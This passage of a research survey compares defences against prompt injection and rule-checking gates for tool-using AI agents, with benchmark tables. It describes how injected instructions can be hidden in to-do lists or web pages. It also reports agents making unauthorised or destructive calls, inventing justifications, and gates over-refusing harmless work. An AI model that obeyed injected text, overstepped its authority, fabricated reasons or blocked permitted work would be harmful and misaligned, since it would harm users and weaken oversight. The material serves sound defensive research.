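| Progent | 10.3 / 2.5 | 15.8 / 0.5 | 10.3 / 0.2 |
| DRIFT | 2.3 / 0.4 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
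| CaMeL | 0.7 / 0.0 | no result | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SecureGARD | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD with either model. This is a large improvement for GPT-4o-mini, which carried out between a quarter and a half of the attacks without SecureGARD. Undefended Qwen3.8-Flash was already much less vulnerable. Attacks on it succeeded less than 3% of the time on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which left little for any defence to prevent. The rate exceeded 10% only on ASB.

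The researchers also ran SecureGARD on AgentDojo with five different models, and the attack success rate was 0% for all of them. They repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with four random seeds, each covering the same 477 attack cases, and no attack succeeded in the 1,908 runs. If the 477 cases were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true attack success rate *p* would satisfy (1 − *p*)⁴⁷⁷ = 0.05, which gives about 0.6%. The cases reuse the same tasks and attacker goals, so the real uncertainty is greater. The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

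AgentDojo is the weakest test of whether SecureGARD works on new tasks. SecureGARD's developers used 40% of the AgentDojo tasks as training material for the ontology and another 10% to veto bad rules, and the reported scores cover all 97 tasks, including that half. The developers then used the ontology unchanged on ASB and AgentDyn, so those results are better evidence that the rules transfer to unfamiliar tools.

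The ranking of the other defences depends partly on how researchers set them up. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, well below the 10.3% in the table. Progent uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical rules, to detect when an update would widen the agent's permissions. Developers can deny all such updates, approve them all or ask a person. This setting and the choice of model can change the results.

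### The loss of ordinary tasks

A gate that refused every call would also have an attack success rate of zero, so the next table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack, again with GPT-4o-mini first.

| Defence | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 / 87.3 | 51.7 / 23.7 | 46.7 / 73.3 |
| Tool Filter | 59.5 / 53.1 | no result | 6.7 / 0.0 |
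| Progent | 45.3 / 67.3 | 25.5 / 20.0 | 6.7 / 15.0 |
| DRIFT | 57.3 / 65.7 | 26.5 / 29.3 | 18.3 / 11.7 |
| CaMeL | 30.3 / 29.1 | no result | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SecureGARD | 58.8 / 61.4 | 34.8 / 35.3 | 20.0 / 26.7 |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL prevented every attack but completed no tasks. SecureGARD did better than the other four defences on that benchmark, but it still sharply reduced task success. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the success rate without attacks fell from 73.3% to 26.7% (from 44 of the 60 tasks to 16), and the rate under attack fell from 69.6% to 21.2%.

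If an agent handled 10,000 tasks like AgentDyn's and 100 of them contained an attack, undefended Qwen3.8-Flash would carry out about two of the attacks at the benchmark's rates. SecureGARD would prevent both, but the agent would fail about 4,700 more legitimate tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD would prevent about 50 attacks, and the agent would fail about 2,700 more legitimate tasks. A bank might accept that tradeoff if each attack could empty an account. The tradeoff with Qwen3.8-Flash is harder to justify unless real attacks would succeed far more often than those in the benchmark.

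The results on AgentDojo and ASB are better. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SecureGARD raised success under attack from 37.3% to 61.6%, because injected instructions no longer distracted the agent from the user's task. With Qwen3.8-Flash, success under attack barely changed (69.8% compared with 69.9%), but success without an attack fell by about 26 percentage points. On ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash completed more tasks with SecureGARD than without it.

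Xiong and colleagues don't break down the AgentDyn losses by cause, but AgentDyn's design suggests some explanations. An agent might have to fetch a one-time passcode from an email before it can log in, even though the user never mentioned a passcode. If the gate doesn't recognise this step as part of the user's goal, it will refuse a necessary action. A filter that removes instructions from outside text could also delete the request for the code.

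Li, Wen and colleagues found related problems when they tested the other four defences with several models. Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but that the agent needed later. CaMeL wrote its program too early to respond to what the agent found. Progent's mistakes about permissions accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool, and DRIFT relied too heavily on its first plan. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, 30.0% with DRIFT, and less than 10% with each of the other three.

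Some of this loss might be avoidable in practice. AgentDyn instructed agents to finish each task without asking the user for confirmation, since they otherwise stopped and waited. In a real deployment, a gate could prompt the user to confirm a doubtful step. That would save some tasks, though a user who got many prompts might start approving steps without reading them.

The checks can add little to an agent's token use and running time. On ASB with Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD used about as many tokens and as much time as the undefended agent, and less of both than the other defences tested. By contrast, Li, Liu and colleagues found that CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent on AgentDojo.

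### How much the ontology contributes

Xiong and colleagues removed four parts of SecureGARD in turn and repeated the AgentDojo test with GPT-4o-mini to see which ones stopped the attacks.

Without state reasoning, the gate no longer compared an action's requirements with the facts in the ABox. Attack success rose from 0% to 0.21%, or one run in 477. Task success under attack fell by 10.7 percentage points. The contact lookup in the payroll example depends on state reasoning, which prevented few of the benchmark's attacks.

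Removing the rule that ties actions to the user's goal had a larger effect on security, raising attack success to 1.7%, or about eight runs. The rule covers a wide range of attacks because injected instructions are usually for actions the user never requested. This rule is part of the ontology, but a simpler gate could enforce a similar one without a description of preconditions or effects.

The other two parts mainly help the agent complete its work. Removing the shared descriptions of actions lowered the agent's task success by 34.1 percentage points in ordinary runs and 29.3 points under attack. Disabling recovery, which lets an agent obtain a missing fact and try again, lowered it by 8.3 and 9.8 points, while the attack success rate stayed at 0%. The *waiting* verdict therefore reduces false refusals more than it prevents attacks.

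Even without the goal rule, attacks succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, compared with 27.3% for the undefended agent, so something else must have stopped most of them. A likely candidate is a filter that none of the four tests removed. It alters tool outputs before the agent, the grounding step or the ABox receives them, and leaves unaffected fields intact.

The researchers traced what happened in all 477 attacked runs:

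| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| The filter altered at least one tool output | 421 |
| The agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal | 38 |
| The gate rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attack succeeded | 0 |

The last few rows can overlap because an agent may propose several actions in one run. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time, which corresponds to about 130 runs. With SecureGARD, the agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal in only 38 runs, so most of the reduction happened before any such call reached the gate. The filter probably caused much of this reduction, though the gate's other feedback may also have kept the agent on its task.

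DRIFT's results support this interpretation. In Li, Liu and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, masking conflicting instructions, with no other defence, cut attack success from 30.67% to 8.96%. Success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 63.55% to 61.49%. A fixed plan without masking cut attack success further, to 2.14%, but reduced success on ordinary tasks to 43.22%. SecureGARD's filter may work differently, so these figures don't measure its contribution. Measuring that would take one test with the gate on and the filter off, and another with the reverse.

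The perfect score also doesn't rule out harm, because an attack-aligned action went ahead in 26 runs. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's whole goal. One goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an agent often did only one of the two. If it only booked the hotel, the benchmark would record no success, but the user might still have to pay for the room. The SecureGARD paper doesn't describe the actions in the 26 runs, so it isn't clear how many would have caused harm.

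ASB provides stronger evidence for the ontology. With GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD with its initial ontology reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 4.3%. Adding 24 rules, which the developers had derived from training runs on AgentDojo, reduced it to 0%. The rest of the system presumably stayed the same, so the new rules appear to have stopped the remaining attacks.

### What fixed attacks cannot show

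The main experiments use attack text that other researchers wrote without SecureGARD in mind. Real attackers can test an attack and revise it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but not a modified one. In their tests, a message that addressed the agent by the wrong model's name worked about half as often as one with no name. Choosing the best of four messages for each case raised attack success above that of any single message.

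*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a language model revised based on whether they succeeded. Most defences that had worked well against fixed attacks were noticeably weaker against revised ones. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack let through a substantial share of the revised ones. Revised attacks also succeeded more than twice as often against DRIFT, though the rates stayed fairly low. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's request, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall because it tracks where data came from rather than looking for suspicious wording.

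Ma and colleagues did not test SecureGARD. Its rules about facts and goals should be hard to defeat by rephrasing, since an email can't create a verified fact, however persuasive. Its filter may be easier to evade. It altered text in 88% of attacked runs, so if an attacker found wording it missed, the gate would have to stop many more bad calls than it did in the experiment. The ablation tests can't show how well the gate would do this.

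Fixed attacks can also make newer models look safer than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues consider it likely that developers have trained many recent models on widely used attack messages, including the standard one from AgentDojo. They also describe their benchmark's attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out only 0.3% of fixed attacks without any defence, so every defence they added appeared almost perfect. Some of the improvement may still be real, since Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Finding out whether a model resists injection in general or only recognises old attacks requires testing new attacks on agents with and without a gate.

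Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally worked best when the user's request let outside text determine the action. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies both the action and the new value. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the recipient to the file, while "do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to someone else's text. An attacker can then write the injected instruction as one more item on the list, which gives a filter little basis for removing it.

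DRIFT and Progent mostly withstood these attacks, often because they allowed only tools that read data. This restriction also prevents an agent from completing a legitimate to-do list that includes a payment. SecureGARD's goal rule has the same trade-off. If it treats every item on the list as part of the user's goal, it will allow an item the attacker added, but if it allows only what the user stated directly, it will refuse most of the list.

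Some attacks don't need a tool call. For example, a hotel's web page could contain an instruction to recommend that hotel in the agent's final answer. The agent would search for hotels as requested, every call would pass the gate, and the user would receive advice written by the hotel's owner. A filter might remove the instruction, but the gate can't stop the attack because none of the calls is improper.

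## Experiments on precondition checks in multi-step tasks

Agents also make harmful calls when nobody is attacking them. An agent may change an account before checking who is asking, book travel that company rules forbid, or cancel something it can't restore. A precondition check can block such calls, but blocking a call can also prevent the agent from finishing a legitimate task. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often agents break the rules and how often they complete their tasks.

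### One rule in three places

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated banking tasks, such as disputing a charge or closing an account. A second language model played the customer. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything. The researchers recorded an unauthorised write whenever a state-changing call ran before a successful call to `log_verification`.

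They tried putting this rule in three places:

- **Written skills.** Three text files in the prompt, about 4,600 tokens in total, described the bank's procedures in ordinary English. The model could still use any tool at any time.
- **A state machine.** Code divided the conversation into phases, including verification, planning and execution, and offered only certain tools in each. If the agent reached the execution phase with an unverified customer, the code sent it back to verification.
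- **The tools.** A gate intercepted every write. If no verification had succeeded yet, it returned a request to verify instead of running the call.

The next table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which received exactly the bank documents that each task required.

| Place of the rule | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, nothing added | 4.3% | 0.462 | 0.9 cents |
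| Written skills | 5.4% | 0.484 | 1.2 cents |
| State machine | 4.4% | 0.200 | 1.6 cents |
| Tools | 0.0% | 0.490 | 2.2 cents |

With the check on the tools, none of the agent's 467 writes came before verification.

The state machine failed to enforce the rule because it checked the phase of the conversation instead of the call. Its code had to infer the phase, and if it misclassified the phase as giving advice or confirming a finished task, a write could run without any check. The gate on the tools didn't depend on the phase, because every write had to pass through it.

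Besides enforcing the rule, the state machine withheld tools, so a wrong guess about the phase could leave the agent without a tool it needed. The share of tasks in which the agent repeated a failing call at least four times in a row rose from 1.1% to 6.7%. The low task success is therefore evidence against this design, not against deterministic checks in general.

The gate's code guarantees the zero in the table, so the task success rate is more informative. It did not fall, as the agent completed 47 of 96 tasks with the gate and 43 of 93 without it. The difference is too small to show that the gate helped, since repeat runs of the same set-up differed by about three tasks. The gate also had little to block, because only four baseline tasks contained an unauthorised write.

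Lim and colleagues tested the gate on the tools only with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a harder test, because without added rules it made an unauthorised write in 41.7% of tasks. Written skills reduced this to 15.6%, but task success fell from 0.250 to 0.156. The state machine reduced unauthorised writes to 11.7% and task success to 0.053. It is unclear how many tasks a model like Haiku would complete if the gate refused its calls much more often than DeepSeek's.

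Violation rates also depend on the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made an unauthorised write in 32.0% of tasks with GPT-4o mini as the customer, but in 10.4% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Rates from studies with different simulated customers are therefore not comparable. A low rate can also mean that an agent never gets far enough to break the rule. Gemma 4, a small open model, made only 0.33 writes per task, compared with 3.5 to 5.3 for the larger models. In one task it made the same customer lookup 27 times.

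The banking rule required only that some verification had succeeded, so it would not stop an agent that verified one customer and then changed another customer's account. Preventing that takes a rule that links the two calls.

### Rules about the order of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. In one of its test domains, an online shop, the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. In simplified form, the rule is:

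```
before  get_order_details(order)
there must have been a call to  find_user_id_by_email(email)
such that  the call found a user
      and  that user owns the order
      and  the order exists
```

The second condition links the two calls, so identifying one customer doesn't give the agent access to another customer's order.

Agent-C keeps a trace, which is a list of the calls so far with their inputs, their outputs and the relevant state. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

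1. It fetches any facts the rules mention, such as the order's owner, directly from the tools.
2. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
4. It uses Z3, a program that solves such formulas, to test whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy all the rules.
5. If one could, the call runs. Otherwise, the model has to produce a different call, and after a set number of failures Agent-C returns an error.

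A rule about earlier calls can be checked immediately, because nothing the agent does later can change those calls. Under a rule about later calls, such as one that requires a confirmation after every refund, the agent can issue the refund but can't end the run normally until it has sent the confirmation. It can still give up and end with an error.

With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the part of the call that broke the rule and generate a different continuation, much as constrained decoding enforces a grammar. The providers of closed models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C prompts those models again. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks when Agent-C regenerated part of the call and 36.5% when it prompted the model again.

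Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeys the rules, it still obeys them after any call that Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' state, so it doesn't cover two agents issuing refunds on the same order at once.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks with cooperative customers. Every run with Agent-C obeyed the rules. The table compares these runs with runs of the same models without Agent-C.

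| Model and domain | Runs that obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

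Success rose in all six cases, but the study counts a run as successful only if the agent completed the task and obeyed the rules. Some of the gain may therefore come from runs that would have completed the task anyway and now do so without breaking the rules.

Fixing rule violations didn't always make the task succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of its airline runs, yet Agent-C raised its success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Most of those runs may have had other faults, or Agent-C may have caused some tasks to fail while helping others succeed.

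Agent-C's check also took time, raising Qwen3-32B's average from 333 to 480 seconds per task. On the airline tasks, the same model completed slightly more tasks with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, than with Agent-C (38.7% compared with 35.8%), but AgentSpec let through rule violations in about a fifth of the runs.

Agent-C's source for the customer's approval is weaker than its sources for other facts. Some rules require this approval, so the researchers gave the agent a tool named `action_confirmed` to record it. If the model calls the tool without asking the customer, the trace will contain an approval that the customer never gave. A confirmation button that the customer presses would be more reliable.

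### Advice after a refusal

An agent told only that a call is forbidden may keep repeating it. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a system that also suggests an allowed call. Their running example is a company's travel manual with three rules: employees must check the distance before any booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if they have an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

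A language model first translates the manual into formal rules, once for all tasks. The rules about order use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The first travel rule becomes

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) **W** distance checked,

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and **W** means "weak until". No booking may take place until the agent has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it may never book. The rule applies to each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. Another set of rules limits the values of arguments, such as the class of travel.

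MENTOR then models the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. For each position in the game, it computes two sets of calls. *Unsafe* calls break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. *Progressing* calls bring the agent closer to completing a duty, such as making the booking the user requested. Looking ahead can catch some dead ends that a check on the current state alone would miss, as long as those dead ends follow from the rules in the manual.

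Suppose a user requests a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The run could go as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, cites the first rule and suggests checking the distance.
2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so a flight is allowed.
3. The agent tries to book business class. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same booking in economy.
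4. The agent books an economy seat, and the booking succeeds.
5. The agent ends the task. MENTOR would have blocked this step if the agent had not yet made a successful booking, up to a fixed limit on the number of calls.

Without a check, agents often invented an urgent reason when the booking tool asked for one. MENTOR avoids this by having a separate language model extract the reason from the user's original request. The agent can't add a reason later, although the separate model may misread the request.

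The researchers' records include runs in which other systems blocked calls without giving the agent useful advice. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and five runs ended without any flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, on the grounds that the agent needed the user's confirmation. The manual didn't require confirmation for those calls.

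Anand and colleagues report the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five of five runs. This measure is strict, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of success in each run would pass all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 62% to 77% on a company's IT operations and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on the airline tasks but only from 23% to 26% in retail, a gain well within the margin of error.

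Weaker agents often gained more. On a set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 76%, while Qwen3.6-27B rose from 82% to 90%. These gains combine the effects of blocking and advice. The comparison with AgentSpec helps separate the two effects, because the researchers gave AgentSpec rules from MENTOR's translation process. On the IT tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a check, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Advice and looking ahead may therefore matter about as much as blocking, but each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

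MENTOR's advice can be wrong because it relies on a translation of the manual that isn't guaranteed to be correct. The system also doesn't check what the agent tells people. Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that require a conversation with a customer, and such tasks make up much of the work in the banking and shop studies.

### Checking results as well as calls

*ToolGate* checks a tool's output after the call as well as its preconditions beforehand. The system first retrieves ten tools whose descriptions match the agent's current need, and a ranking model scores them. It then removes every tool whose precondition fails and rescales the remaining scores:

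*p*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) · *c*(*t*) / Σ *r*(*u*) · *c*(*u*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the ranking score of tool *t*, *c*(*t*) is 1 if its precondition is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all ten candidates. If only three candidates had scores above zero, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first failed its precondition, the other two would have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

After the chosen tool runs, the system tests its output against a postcondition, a condition the result must meet. If the output passes, the system can use its contents as trusted facts when checking later preconditions. If it fails, the system discards the output, leaves the recorded state unchanged and tries another tool.

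In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the postcondition also requires the humidity, so the system rejects this answer and calls a second weather tool. The first answer would have satisfied the user, so the overly strict postcondition only wastes one lookup. With a refund tool, it could lead to a second payment, just as a lost reply can. When a postcondition fails for a tool that changes something, the system should therefore mark the state as unknown.

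The researchers removed parts of the system in turn to separate the effect of the contracts from the effect of tool retrieval. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real Model Context Protocol servers. ReACT is a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
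|---|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| Without preconditions | 52.5 | 34.5 |
| Without postconditions | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| Without either | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| ReACT | 36.0 | 25.6 |

Retrieval and ranking without contracts did barely better than ReACT, so the contracts account for nearly all of the improvement. With GPT-5.2, removing the postconditions lowered the score by 10.8 percentage points, and removing the preconditions lowered it by 4.5, or about five of the 118 tasks. Removing both lowered it by more than the sum of the two, which suggests that when only one check is removed, the other catches some of the errors that the missing one would have caught.

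The precondition check rejected 17.6% of all calls, mostly for mistakes simpler than a missing earlier step. Invented values accounted for 8.4 percentage points, format errors for 5.1, and missing required steps for 4.1. A schema and a lookup of known identifiers could have caught many of the invented values and format errors. Postcondition checks rejected another 11.8% of calls, more than half of which had returned empty results.

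On ToolBench, a larger benchmark, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate passed between 85.5% and 93.0% of tasks, depending on the task group, about three percentage points more than with the strongest competing method. The results deserve some caution because the researchers give no margins of error and their conclusion describes ToolGate as a benchmark for deciding when to refuse a tool, which doesn't match the system they tested.

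### Checking whether an action can be undone

A precondition can also concern whether an action could be undone if it turned out to be a mistake. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that allows a state-changing call only if the gate can find a good enough way to undo the call.

POLAR's ontology has two layers, which correspond roughly to a TBox and an ABox. People write the first layer, which describes how each tool's changes can be undone. Software rebuilds the second at every turn from the database and the calls that have already run. The first layer uses five relations:

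| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | another tool exactly undoes the change | *w* |
| `bounded_reversibility` | the same tool can undo its own change while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| `compensates` | another action partly undoes the change, at some cost | *w* · (1 − *l*) |
| `irreversibly_consumes` | the action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
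| `external_side_effect` | the action has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email | 0 |

The weight *w* is the author's confidence in the entry, greater than 0 and at most 1. The loss *l* is what the undo step can't recover, such as a cancellation fee.

The gate searches for an undo sequence as follows:

1. It starts with the most recent of the proposed calls and works backwards.
2. For each call, it finds every approved undo step in the first layer and uses the second layer to test any condition attached to it.
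3. It combines these steps into possible undo sequences, with one step for each call.
4. It gives each sequence the score of its weakest step, φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ).
5. If at least one sequence scores 0.80 or more, the gate allows the calls and records the sequence with the smallest total loss. Otherwise, it refuses them and reports the step that caused the problem.

Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's flight and add a bag. The passenger could change back to the old flight but might have to pay a fare difference. If the author gave that undo step a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, its score would be

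0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855.

If the reservation is open and the bag can be removed while it remains open, removing the bag gets a weight of 0.99, the value Kang and colleagues use for steps of this kind. The sequence then scores min(0.855, 0.99) = 0.855, so the gate allows both calls. With a loss of 0.20 for the fare difference, the flight step would score only 0.76, too low to pass the gate. If the agent also tried to email the passenger a travel certificate, the score would be zero, because an email is an external side effect.

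Using the lowest step score keeps many harmless actions from hiding one permanent action. Ten steps that score 0.99 and one that scores zero have an average of 0.90, which would pass the threshold. But POLAR neither runs nor simulates the undo sequence, so it can approve an action whose effects turn out to be permanent.

The researchers tested six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

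| Model | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.182 | +0.053 | +0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.111 | +0.038 | −0.100 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.110 | −0.053 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.109 | 0.000 | −0.026 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.073 | +0.020 | −0.242 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.119 | −0.060 | −0.209 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 settings. In a second analysis of only matching runs, the 95% confidence interval for the change in reward was entirely above zero in four settings and entirely below zero in another four. The two models with the best airline results before the check was added, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with POLAR on the airline tasks and much worse on the retail tasks.

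The retail losses probably come from false refusals. With gpt-oss-120B, POLAR blocked 150 requests to return delivered goods and 103 to exchange them. The ontology treats these actions as external side effects, so they score zero, even though a return is often what the customer wants. POLAR's score measures only how easily someone could reverse an action, so the gate can also allow a flight change that the customer doesn't want.

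The airline gains may not come from the ontology either. Kang and colleagues repeated the airline test on Qwen3-8B with only the `inverse_of` relation. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full ontology in the same series of tests. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't show a benefit beyond refusing more calls. Refusing changes may help because some customers ask for changes that the airline's policy forbids. A gate that blocks all changes gets those tasks right without distinguishing reversible changes from irreversible ones.

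Asking the customer before an irreversible action might avoid many false refusals. POLAR has a mode that does this, but the researchers withheld its comparative results because the averages in their archive didn't match the table they had submitted.

### Measuring false refusals by task success

Kang and colleagues counted 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody labelled them as harmful or legitimate, so the false refusal rate is unknown. Task success is the usual substitute. It shows only the net effect of a check:

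change in success = share of tasks saved − share of tasks spoiled.

A gain of two percentage points could mean that the check fixed 2% of tasks and broke none, or that it fixed 20% and broke 18%. Running the same tasks with and without the check helps distinguish these cases. In the banking study, across five models that had the right documents, the state machine passed 22 tasks that the baseline failed and failed 95 that the baseline passed. For written skills, the numbers were 36 and 49. Chance explains some of these changes, since an unchanged agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time.

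What counts as task success also depends on how a benchmark scores it. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of models. Early versions of the leaderboard compared the text of a call with a reference answer, which can penalise harmless differences in wording. The multi-turn tests instead run the calls in simulated services and check the state at the end of each turn, along with the results the reference solution needed. An agent can therefore delete a file and create it again without losing points.

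The same tests penalise agents for asking permission before a destructive action, such as deleting a file or placing an order. In the base set, 322 of 734 reference turns contain such an action, and none includes a confirmation. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so an agent that asks first fails the turn. An agent behind a gate that required it to ask would fail too.

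Kovalenko and Redchych added a score based on the effects of each call. They ran all 128 functions in the simulators and compared the state before and after. They found that 79 functions only read data and 49 changed the state. They also repeated each call that changed the state to see whether the second call had any further effect. Deleting a file a second time changes nothing because the call fails, while copying a file a second time can change the state again.

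Whether a change is destructive is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers counted an action as destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, affects other people, moves money or acts on the physical world. Two people and two language models used this definition to label 49 changes, and all four labels matched for 38 of them. The labels differed, for example, for removing an empty directory. The final list includes the 24 functions that at least one annotator labelled destructive.

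A program then replays each logged run and compares it with the reference solution. It counts repeated changes, unnecessary reads, and destructive actions that the task didn't call for. To pass, a run must meet the leaderboard's original criteria and contain none of these actions. The scoring doesn't use a language model.

Across 11 open models, the new score barely changed the ranking, but the leading model lost 14.5 percentage points because of unrequested destructive calls that its original score did not reflect. Adding labels such as "destructive" to the tool descriptions made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested. Developers who want such labels to have an effect should therefore enforce them with a gate.

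The researchers also replaced the silent user with one who answered requests for confirmation. Models that asked questions gained up to four percentage points, mainly because they could clarify what the user wanted, but they rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six while getting confirmation for every such action. A gate that required confirmation would therefore interrupt nearly all of these conversations, and each interruption would count as a failure on the original leaderboard.

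## How action ontologies are written, learned and updated

A gate needs a contract for every tool, and a wrong contract makes it block legitimate calls or allow harmful ones. People can write contracts by hand, or a language model can infer them from documentation and records of past runs. In studies that examine the errors, language models leave out needed preconditions more often than they add wrong ones. Missing preconditions are also harder to notice than wrong ones.

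### Writing an ontology by hand

Suppose the shop wants to let its agent change delivery addresses. The author first lists the harmful changes of state, because several tools can cause the same harm. Here, a thief could redirect a customer's parcel, or someone could change the address after the parcel has left, so that the record no longer matches the parcel's actual destination.

The author then chooses the action types. `update_order` would be too broad, since it would cover new addresses, gift notes and cancelled items, which need different preconditions. `update_address_on_website` would be too narrow, since the shop would have to write the same rules again for its phone system. As a practical test, two tools belong to one action type if they need the same preconditions and have the same effects.

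Next come the parameter classes. If the address is plain text, the gate can't distinguish one the customer has used before from one that appeared in an email a minute ago. The author therefore defines `SavedAddress` as a subclass of `Address`. With these classes, the contract could read:

```
change_delivery_address(order: Order, to: Address)
  requires  the customer who placed the order is verified
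  requires  the order has not been dispatched
  requires  to is a SavedAddress of that customer, or the
            customer confirmed it with a code sent by phone
  effect    delivery_address(order) = to
  effect    any earlier delivery quote for the order lapses
```

The second effect is easy to forget. Without it, the gate could let the agent charge a domestic delivery price for a parcel that is now going abroad.

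The author then maps each tool to the action types it can carry out. The shop's `edit_order` tool changes an address only if the call includes an address field, so the mapping depends on the arguments. A call that changes both the address and the items has to meet the preconditions for both actions. Documentation may omit some of a tool's effects, so the author should also run the tool on a test copy of the database and compare the records before and after.

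The last step is to test the contract with calls that must pass and calls that must fail:

| Sequence of calls | Expected result |
|---|---|
| verify customer 318, change their order to a saved address | both run |
| change the address without verifying anyone | refused at call 1 |
| verify customer 318, change another customer's order | refused at call 2 |
| verify customer 318, dispatch the order, change its address | refused at call 3 |

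A test of a forbidden sequence should specify which call the gate must refuse. Otherwise the last test would pass even if a faulty contract blocked the identity check and the agent never got as far as the address. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses tests of this form for planning models. Each failing plan comes with the position of the first action that must not run, and every action before it must work.

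### OWL-S, an earlier attempt

Researchers tried to describe online services in this way long before language models could call them. In 2004 they submitted OWL-S, an ontology for web services, to W3C. It has three parts: a profile that describes what a service does, a process model that lists its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects, and a grounding that links these to the actual messages. A bookseller could state that a purchase requires a valid credit card and results in a charge and a delivery. Software agents would then find, combine and call such services without a programmer connecting them.

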